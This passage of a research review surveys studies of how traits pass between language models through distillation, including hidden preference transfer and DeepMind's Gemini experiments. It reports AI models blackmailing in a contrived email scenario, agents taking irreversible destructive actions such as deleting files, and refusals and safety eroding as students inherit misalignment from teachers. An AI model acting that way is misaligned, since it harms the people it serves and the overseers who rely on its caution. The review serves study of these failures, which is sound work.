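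Brockers and colleagues expect a version of this to hold for language models. The output vectors of the number tokens would correspond to $\Omega_A$, and those of the animal tokens to $\Omega_C$. Models in the same family often arrange their token vectors in similar ways, so they might be compatible without sharing any weights. The transfer that Tang and colleagues saw between models with the same or similar tokenizers is consistent with this idea but does not test it. Blank and colleagues could not pass a preference for cats between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, which is evidence against the idea unless they used too little data to see the effect.

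### More data, and small effects that add up

The amount of data changes what a student appears to have learned. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different amounts of number data from teachers that had a favorite animal or plant. After subtracting the gains of a control student, they checked whether the teacher's favorite had gained more than every alternative on a fixed list.

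This was true for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000. Small datasets often moved the student toward something similar to the right answer, such as whales instead of dolphins, or lions instead of another big cat. When the researchers fixed the total at 60,000 training rows and varied how many were distinct, the favorite became clearer as the number of distinct examples rose, so repeating examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

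A more dangerous trait also grew with the amount of data. When a student was trained on numbers from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt, language-model judges called 10.7% of its answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. A developer who tested a student trained on a small sample could miss unsafe behavior that the full dataset would produce.

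Dong and colleagues then tried transfer between model families. They used a system prompt to give a Qwen teacher an identity, either its own or another model's, such as Claude or GPT. They then removed all such names from its output and trained a Gemma student on the result. The student came to rank the assigned identity first for all five names tested. This took 20,000 examples for "Qwen", 50,000 for "Llama" and "Mistral", and 100,000 for "Claude" and "GPT". The controls were trained on data from an ordinary Qwen teacher, so the result was not just a general effect of Qwen's text on Gemma. Preferences for animals and plants also grew with more data when the teacher and student came from different families, but they were weaker and noisier than when both came from the same family.

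Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory that could explain why quantity matters. They represent a system prompt $s$ by one vector, $\phi(s)$, and a request $p$ with its answer $r$ by another, $\psi(p,r)$. Their hypothesis is that an inner product of the two approximates the model's log-probability:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\ \phi(s) \rangle$$

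The vectors have roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The preference gap that Liu and colleagues used, with no system prompt as the baseline, then measures how strongly an example correlates with the behavior that $s$ asks for:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\ \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. Most examples are unrelated to the behavior, but nearly all have a small positive or negative gap. Together, many examples with slightly positive gaps can make the student show the behavior.

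Aden-Ali and colleagues selected training data from an existing dataset of better and worse answers instead of having a teacher write it. They gave a model a system prompt telling it to respond in Spanish, and kept only the pairs for which the prompt most shifted the model toward the better answer over the worse one. The original dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The same method produced animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona, and the effects carried over to students from other model families. One interpretation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such experiments strengthen tendencies already present in the student rather than sending it new information.

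The theory also suggests that more data might make up for less similarity between teacher and student. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each training example moves a student built from the teacher's model toward the trait by 0.05 on average, and a student built from another model by 0.01, both with random variation of about 1. Over $n$ examples, the average effect adds up in proportion to $n$, but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 examples, the same-model student has moved 500 units, five times the random error of about 100. The other student has moved only 100 units with the same error, and would need 250,000 examples to reach the same ratio. Real training is not this simple, and if different examples favor the trait in the two models, more data won't help. That may be why Liu and colleagues could not transfer an owl preference between model families,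 even when they selected the most owl-like number sequences.

Richer text seems to help traits transfer between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer is possible when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects.

### What closeness buys

Tang and colleagues measured the advantage most clearly when they kept the teachers and their numbers fixed and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of 72 such comparisons among Pythia models, and in all 15 among OLMo models, the student that shared the teacher's base model acquired the stronger preference at every point they measured.

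The student that shared the teacher's model also acquired the preference sooner. Average transfer within the same Pythia model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data, while transfer between different Pythia models was still rising after 20. In the two exceptions, the student from a different model overtook the same-model student late in training, after the same-model student's preference had peaked and declined.

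When a student trains on a teacher's text, a shared base model makes transfer larger, faster and less dependent on the choice of settings, but it isn't required. Dong and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between models is not a reliable safeguard. Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in models with at most a few billion weights, so it does not show how strongly a complex disposition would pass between large models from different developers.

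## Do production models inherit traits from the models that train them?

Developers often train a new model partly on text from an existing one, so a quirk in one release can reappear in the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for this personality tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

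Mentions of goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks SFT contributed, because developers reuse a model's own answers as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 inheriting the habit through SFT, but measuring how much those examples contributed would require training a version of the model without them.

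In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published comparisons of this kind for Gemini in an informal research update. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Three hereditary traits in Gemini

The researchers studied distress, date confusion and blackmail, three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after only pretraining and SFT. They could leave out reinforcement learning because Google DeepMind had already reported that it barely changed Gemini's scores on safety tests.

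To measure distress, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a second model rated the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. They adapted this test from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), which found that the rejections were the main cause of distress. When neutral messages such as "Continue" replaced rejections such as "No, that's not right", frustration stayed flat throughout the conversation, averaging about 1.7 on impossible puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary user requests.

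The test for date confusion used 800 prompts asking the model to summarize documents dated 2026. The score was the share of answers in which the model doubted, in its reasoning or its reply, that the year was 2026. This trait may not be unique to Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on three open models and found some date confusion in Google's Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen.

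The blackmail test was a modified version of a contrived scenario in which a model handles a company's email and learns of an affair it could use as leverage. The score was the share of runs in which the model used the affair as leverage.

Deleting the SFT examples that show such a trait may not remove it. When the researchers deleted examples of distress from Gemini's own SFT data, the trait persisted.

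### Exchanging the teacher

To find out where the traits came from, the researchers used a method they call post-training diffing, in which they swap parts one at a time between a training pipeline that produces a trait and one that does not. They compared the pipelines for Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, which differ in the base model, the SFT prompts and the answers to those prompts.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. Olmo's teachers had written the original set. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote another. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. All four students had the same base model and the same prompts, so differences between them came from the answers.

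Blackmail and date confusion persisted in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on the original Olmo answers. Across Gemini, Kimi and GLM, higher-scoring teachers tended to have higher-scoring students, but the scores matched only loosely. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

Training on Olmo's answers made the Gemini student less inclined to blackmail. This student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students did, but when it noticed, it was the least likely to act on it. A lack of skill therefore does not fully explain the missing blackmail, even though the finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity.

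Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. Olmo's prompts may teach the student too little about how to respond to repeated rejection, leaving it to rely on tendencies from pretraining. The two base models do seem to differ here, because Gemini 3 Flash showed significantly more distress than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo data. Alternatively, some of Gemini's own SFT prompts may provoke frustrated answers. The researchers did not investigate further.

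### Deleting answers and replacing them

The researchers next trained students on mixtures of the Gemini and Olmo answers. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answer, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini answers.

They then looked for the prompts that mattered most. An automatic rater picked out 734 prompts for which the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. These groups made up about 7% and 5% of the data. The researchers treated each group in four ways, and the results had the same pattern for date confusion with the date prompts as for blackmail with the roleplay prompts:

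| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to these few prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because a student trained without the 540 roleplay prompts still learns from the other 9,460 Gemini answers, and handles roleplay-like scenarios the way those answers suggest. If Olmo's teachers answer the 540 prompts instead, the student has direct examples of another way to behave. Google DeepMind similarly describes neighboring behavior "leaking in" to fill the gap left by deletion.

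This also shows the limits of the common method of tracing a behavior to its training data by estimating what would happen if a few examples were missing. If any large enough part of the data can produce the trait, removing a few examples changes nothing, so the method doesn't identify a cause.

Blackmail was especially easy to introduce. In one run, it increased even though Gemini answered only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, and Olmo's teachers answered the rest. The 89 prompts came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and Gemini, Olmo's teachers or both had refused each one. Many kinds of Gemini answers may therefore encourage blackmail, although 540 roleplay examples from other teachers outweighed their effect. Google DeepMind interprets the results to mean that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that students acquire this readiness. Date confusion depended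 on more specific data. Of the groups of prompts the researchers tried, only the date prompts affected it more than their number would predict.

### Seven explanations for why filtering fails

Two of Google DeepMind's seven initial hypotheses involve a persona, the character a model adopts as an assistant. On this view, SFT leads the model to infer what sort of assistant would have written all its training examples, and the model then behaves like that assistant in other situations.

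| Hypothesis | Why the trait would survive filtering | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | The filter misses mild examples, and the student extends them | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Answers carry the trait without showing it | Google DeepMind considers it less likely |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, so it imitates what it has read about Gemini | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behave differently |
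| Persona from SFT | The remaining answers still imply an assistant with the trait | Mild support, because random mixing had gradual effects |
| Underspecified prompts | The SFT prompts do not cover the test situation, so pretraining decides | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, possible for distress |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts produce the trait whichever model answers them | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, possible for distress |
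| Fixed in pretraining | The trait would appear after any SFT | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion, while the base model seems to contribute to distress |

The argument against subliminal learning was that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights. But Tang and colleagues have since found subliminal learning between models with different initial weights, so this difference is now only weak evidence against it.

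Two findings give better reasons to doubt that subliminal learning explains most of the result. Number sequences usually passed only slight preferences between different models, whereas a few hundred Gemini answers were enough to produce blackmail. The most effective answers were also related to the trait in an understandable way. But the students trained after deletion are harder to explain, because they acquired date confusion from answers in which the rater had found no dates, and blackmail from answers in which it had found no roleplay. Either mild examples that the rater missed or a signal that no reader would recognize could explain this.

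A separate experiment with Olmo 3 7B supports the persona explanation. Researchers ran a small version of its SFT stage on 25,000 examples and used several methods to rank the examples by their influence on habits such as presenting both sides of an argument. Deleting the top 10% or 25% generally reduced a habit no more than deleting the same number at random, with refusals as the main exception. Training on coding problems alone brought out many of the same habits. The ranking methods did work when the cause was narrow, as in a test where half the data was risky financial advice and the best method reduced harmful answers from 18.7% to zero.

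The researchers suspect that the assistant persona already existed after midtraining, which included instruction data, and that almost any SFT data brings it out. They also found that removing all bold formatting from the SFT data did not reduce bolding in the model's answers. This result is less secure than the others, because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it.

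### A replication with open models

An independent researcher repeated parts of the Gemini study with open-weight models and published the results in another informal post. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT mixture, and the students trained on those answers using low-rank adapters. For the distress experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and training a student about $30.

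The distress experiment used Gemma 3 27B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student. An automatic rater scored the emotion in each answer from 0 to 10, and the researcher deleted the 1,011 answers that scored 1 or more. The student still averaged 0.68 on the distress test, more than a control student whose teacher was Llama 3.1 70B. It showed less distress than its own teacher, and most of its emotional replies were mild, but a few were striking, such as "My mind is going around the drain."

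A stricter filter that combined several passes of the rater nearly doubled the number of deleted answers, to 1,988, but lowered the average only to 0.63. Almost all the newly deleted answers were borderline cases, so the trait was apparently passing through answers in which the raters detected no distress.

The researcher also tested two simpler explanations. One was reply length. Each reply's score depended on its most emotional passage, so longer replies had more chances to score highly. But when the researcher divided the total distress by the number of characters, every student of Gemma still scored above the control.

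The other explanation, the pretraining persona hypothesis, was that the student might have learned that it was Gemma and then imitated the distress Gemma is known for. The researcher removed every answer that contained a name such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained the student again. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much distress. This is evidence against the hypothesis for this pair of models, though not necessarily against it for Gemini.

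Blackmail transferred to only one of three students, Nemotron 3 Super, a model from Nvidia with 120 billion weights. In the version of the scenario used, the model's assigned goal conflicts with the company's plans, and the teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run. Nemotron blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (about 5%) before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 (about 26%) afterward, with rates of 21% to 31% across three training runs.

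Qwen3.5-9B-Base's blackmail rate reached at most 1%, and Llama-3.2-3B blackmailed in 1 of 30 runs. The Llama result is weak evidence about inheritance, because nearly half of that student's outputs in the scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario, and in one run it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. Unlike the other two, Nemotron had already been trained as an assistant, but the researcher found no clear evidence that this explained its different result.

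Deleting examples and replacing their responses also had different effects with Nemotron. Of the 20,000 prompts, 844 involved roleplay. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26.2%, compared with 25.8% for the full data. Replacing their responses with ones from Qwen3.5-9B lowered the rate to 8.7%. The remedy was incomplete, since Qwen3.5-9B's own rate was only 2%.

The third trait was denial of facts that the Chinese government censors. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs about 44% of the time. A classifier flagged only 4 of the teacher's 20,000 training answers as related to sensitive Chinese topics. A Llama-3.2-3B student trained on the rest denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Part of that rise may come from the student learning to answer questions at all, because it started as a base model.

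The researcher then added 660 new prompts about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers to them and fell to about 5% with answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects. How the trait passed through the original 20,000 answers is less clear. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content, which the filter for Chinese topics would have missed, may have carried it.

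*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that censorship did not transfer from DeepSeek, another Chinese teacher, to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. This may be compatible with the Llama result, because GPT-OSS was already a finished assistant while the Llama student was a base model.

### A disposition in correct answers to science questions

Gemini and Gemma acquired their traits during ordinary development, and their answers differ from other models' in many ways. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made a cleaner comparison by giving copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, opposite dispositions. They trained the copies on 22 unfinished statements about decisions, each with two possible endings. One statement describes a change that carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone,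 and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead.

Both teachers and the original Qwen3-32B then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models could answer correctly. This left about 6,900 questions, none of which were harmful requests. They then trained students from three other base models, each student on correct answers from only one teacher.

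They tested the students with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios where an operational goal conflicts with human safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two students based on IBM's Granite model listed nearly the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer ones. The figures below show how often each student avoided the harmful option across all scenarios.

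| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The teachers rank in the same order in every row. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with two more random seeds, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers ranged from 17 to 28 points.

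A developer who tested the students only before and after distillation could have missed the influence of the harm-accepting teacher. That teacher's Ministral and Granite students avoided harm more often after training than before, so they would have looked safer. The influence shows only when they are compared with the original teacher's students, who avoided harm even more often.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen built the teachers from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and almost zero for Granite. Sharing a developer does not explain these differences, because Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers. The disposition was also narrow. Students of different teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

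The teachers also influenced some of the students' decisions about using tools. In another test, an agent can turn to a plainly harmful tool when the permitted one keeps failing. In scenarios where the Granite students called any tool, the student of the harm-accepting teacher used the harmful one 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 26%. The Granite result depended on how the researchers counted unfinished scenarios.

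### What carries the disposition

Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens caused the effect, as they had in number sequences. These tokens, where the two teachers disagreed, made up only about 2% of positions and were mostly ordinary words and formatting. For example, "how" was a divergence token 35% of the time in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. Excluding these positions from the loss reduced the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while excluding the same number of other positions did not reduce it. The rest of the text therefore also transmitted a substantial part of the disposition.

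Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not stop the trait from passing to the students either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, then trained every student on every version. In all nine combinations, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. In the answers that Qwen2.5-7B had rewritten, about 65% of the words from divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

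The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation, with a gap of 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite.

### Does later alignment training remove it?

Developers usually continue training a model after SFT, which might erase an inherited disposition. Tang and Yen tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. They used 5,000 pairs from a general safety dataset and compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the original Qwen3-32B.

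| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | Harm avoidance after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

DPO made every student more cautious but did not erase the teacher's influence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the two teachers' students narrowed only slightly, from 14.6 to 12.8 points. For Granite, it shrank from 16.6 to 7.0, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up far more cautious than the other student had been before DPO. That may be good enough for a developer who needs only an acceptable level of caution. Preference pairs written in the style of ManagerBench also left gaps of 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.6 for Granite.

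Further SFT on 5,000 responses from the same safety dataset made the students much worse. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four, they complied with more harmful requests, and they answered fewer science questions correctly. Damage this broad is better evidence about that SFT procedure than about how firmly the disposition had taken hold.

Replacing the teacher's answers worked better, but it took many more replacements than in the Gemini study. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions. With a quarter replaced, harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.1% to 35.3% for Granite. The student no longer differed significantly from one trained only on the original teacher's answers once half the answers were replaced for Qwen2.5-7B and three quarters for Granite. Google DeepMind could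 focus on roleplay or dates, but the science questions had no such obvious target.

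## Do safety behaviors survive distillation?

A tendency to blackmail or censor can pass from one model to another. Developers would like the tendency to refuse harmful requests, admit ignorance and act cautiously to pass as easily. Much of the research is on teachers that have lost one of these safety behaviors and students that lose it too.

### How much lost refusal reaches the student

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal largely as one direction in the residual stream. To find this direction, the researchers averaged each model's activations over 148 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 165 harmless ones. They then multiplied this vector by a negative number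 $\alpha$ and added it to the activations in eight middle layers while the teacher wrote. A more negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusal more strongly.

The teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, both with and without this steering. The students were copies of the same model, each trained through an adapter on one set of answers. Finally, GPT-4.1 judged how often teachers and students gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

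$$\tau = \frac{S_\alpha - S_0}{T_\alpha - T_0}$$

$T_\alpha$ and $T_0$ are the teacher's rates of unsafe answers with and without steering, and $S_\alpha$ and $S_0$ are the rates for the corresponding students. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92% and its student's rate rose from 6% to 60%, so $\tau = 54/88$, or 0.61.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
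|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama-2's student still looked safe when its teacher answered almost half of the harmful requests, and it changed only after the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. Qwen's students, by contrast, got worse gradually. Konig and colleagues suspect that Llama-2's safety training is harder to undo.

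The same $\alpha$ may disturb the two models by different amounts because their steering vectors differ in length. However, the contrast between the models remains when the teachers are roughly matched by their rate of unsafe answers. In Llama-2, a teacher with 45% unsafe answers produced a student with 5%, while in Qwen, a teacher with 59% produced a student with 25%. Llama-2's ratio of 0.25 is more reliable than its 0.32, which comes from the strongest setting, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate. The study trained only one student per setting. It also had no teacher steered with a random vector, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any direction.

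### Agents that delete first

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can be unsafe without answering any harmful requests. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained teachers on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. Each teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "purge" and "clean", and the student trained on the rest.

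The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where an agent could either delete or do something milder, such as archive or flag. These are the shares of trials in which the agent's first real action was destructive, with three training runs per row:

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 8.8% to 59.8% |
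| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 2.2% to 16.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 5.2% to 22.6% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 0.0% to 28.0% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 3.6% to 37.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B | 3.8% | 33.1% | All above 3.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 6.6% | 22.8% | All above 6.6% |

Size made no consistent difference, and results varied more between runs of the same experiment than between most rows of the table. On average, the habit also passed to students from another model family, though one of the three Qwen 7B students became less destructive.

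Part of the increase is unrelated to deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials, apparently because it had learned to commit to one action immediately. A better control is a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

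Dang and colleagues then let the agents look around before acting and executed the agents' tool calls. Both control students chose destructive actions first about 5% of the time, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the deletion-trained teacher's student did so 24.9% of the time. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student. The change was in default behavior when no instruction was given, since students almost always obeyed prompts that explicitly forbade destruction.

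A language model audited 1,200 filtered plans and found only one more to remove, yet the plans were easy to tell apart from the original model's. The teacher wrote about 9 to 14 words and made one tool call, while the original model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. The teacher's terse style can't explain how the habit passes to the student, because the control teachers wrote in the same style. Copying the visible actions can't explain it either. The surviving plans used milder actions than the reversible teacher's plans, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

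The filter may have left a signal of the teacher's habit in the data. It removed 39% to 84% of the 8B teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans, so the mix of remaining tasks depended on the habit. An auditor reading plans one at a time wouldn't notice this. But the habit also transferred at 14B and 32B, where the filter kept most of the data, so the filter can't fully explain the transfer.

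### Misalignment with and without the teacher's text

In both studies, the students trained on text written by their teachers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* compares this with on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text. The researchers used harmful medical or sports answers to misalign Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teachers. Students started from the original model and trained on either 1,200 ordinary prompts about many subjects or 7,500 math problems. The figures show how often the students gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

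| Training method | Ordinary prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-label, on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy, on the student's text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Soft-label, on the teacher's text (off-policy) | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's text did, and nearly as much as training on the teacher's full probabilities. In a test with Qwen3-14B, the student became just as misaligned when the researchers removed its bad answers before they could affect the weights, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples. This suggests that the transfer doesn't depend on the teacher rewarding bad answers the student writes by chance.

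The researchers also separated the effect of the model that wrote the text from that of the teacher, which supplied the probabilities, and found that the teacher mattered far more. A Qwen3-14B teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced a student with 52.8% misaligned answers when the teacher wrote the text, and 51.7% when a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote it. When the sports model was the teacher, the figures were only 16.4% and 12.8%.

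Students distilled on math problems picked up less than half as much misalignment as those distilled on ordinary prompts, even though there were more than six times as many math problems. A math problem gives a teacher little chance to show how it would advise a patient. Still, these students were misaligned about four times as often as the original model.

Aligned teachers could undo a student's misalignment with all three methods, perhaps because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. Tang and Yen had less success using on-policy distillation to make students more cautious than an ordinary teacher would. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.5% of scenarios with the original teacher. The harm-avoiding teacher barely changed that rate (35.8%), while the harm-accepting teacher lowered it to 28.4%. Granite gained 3 points from the harm-avoiding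 teacher, but both students had gained more from training on that teacher's text.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals, but this is weak evidence about whether refusal can pass between models, because their teachers barely differed in how often they refused. On one standard test, the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.5% of harmful requests and the harm-avoiding version with 5.0%.

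### Do distilled reasoning models keep their refusals?

In 2025, DeepSeek released small reasoning models made by training existing models on answers from its large model R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the distilled R1 model it tested was less safe than the original model in every safety test.

Caution about unanswerable questions also fell after distillation. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares Llama 3.3 70B with the version distilled from R1. The distilled model did better on hard science questions, but on every reasoning dataset it recognized fewer of the questions it should have declined to answer.

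A broader comparison, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), found mixed results for distilled reasoning models, with clear problems in stereotyping and overconfidence. On harmless prompts, they produced toxic text 20.3% of the time, against 17.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, and their rate of stereotyping was 10.5%, against 4.9%. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. On moral questions, however, they too often refused or condemned harmless cases. They handled private information better than the ordinary models did.

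None of these comparisons shows whether the teacher was to blame, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals without any teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, provide the missing control. They trained small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, either with the dataset's reference answers alone or with those answers plus the probabilities of a larger, safety-trained model from the same family. These are the rates of unsafe compliance on whichever test changed most under distillation:

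| Student | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | With the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the harmless data did about as much damage with the safety-trained teacher as with no teacher. On this test, distillation was clearly more harmful only for Llama.

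The runs in the table used the usual chat-formatting markers, which made a large difference. Without the markers in training, the distilled Gemma model complied with 19.2% of the harmful requests instead of 51.4%, though it also gained less skill. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. But in their Gemma results, it seems to matter that both the student and the teacher used the markers, because the compliance rate stayed below 19% when only one of them did.

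Harmless training data does not always weaken refusals. In Konig and colleagues' experiment, the students of unsteered teachers gave unsafe answers only 2% and 6% of the time. Those students were learning from text their own model had written, which was unlikely to change their behavior much.

### The claim that copied models lose their safeguards

US companies and officials have made a stronger claim about distillation without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that prevent uses such as developing bioweapons. An *Issue Brief* (2026) published the same day by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says distilled models keep strong coding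 abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source's safety training. Neither document gives measurements to support these claims.

The White House went further in an April 2026 memo, which the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In it, science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Kratsios describes intentional removal of safeguards, whereas Anthropic claims that copying a model's answers fails to reproduce them, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

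The US standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek's models and found that the most secure one, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. This is good evidence that the model was easy to misuse, but it doesn't show that distillation was the reason, because DeepSeek may have done less safety training of its own.

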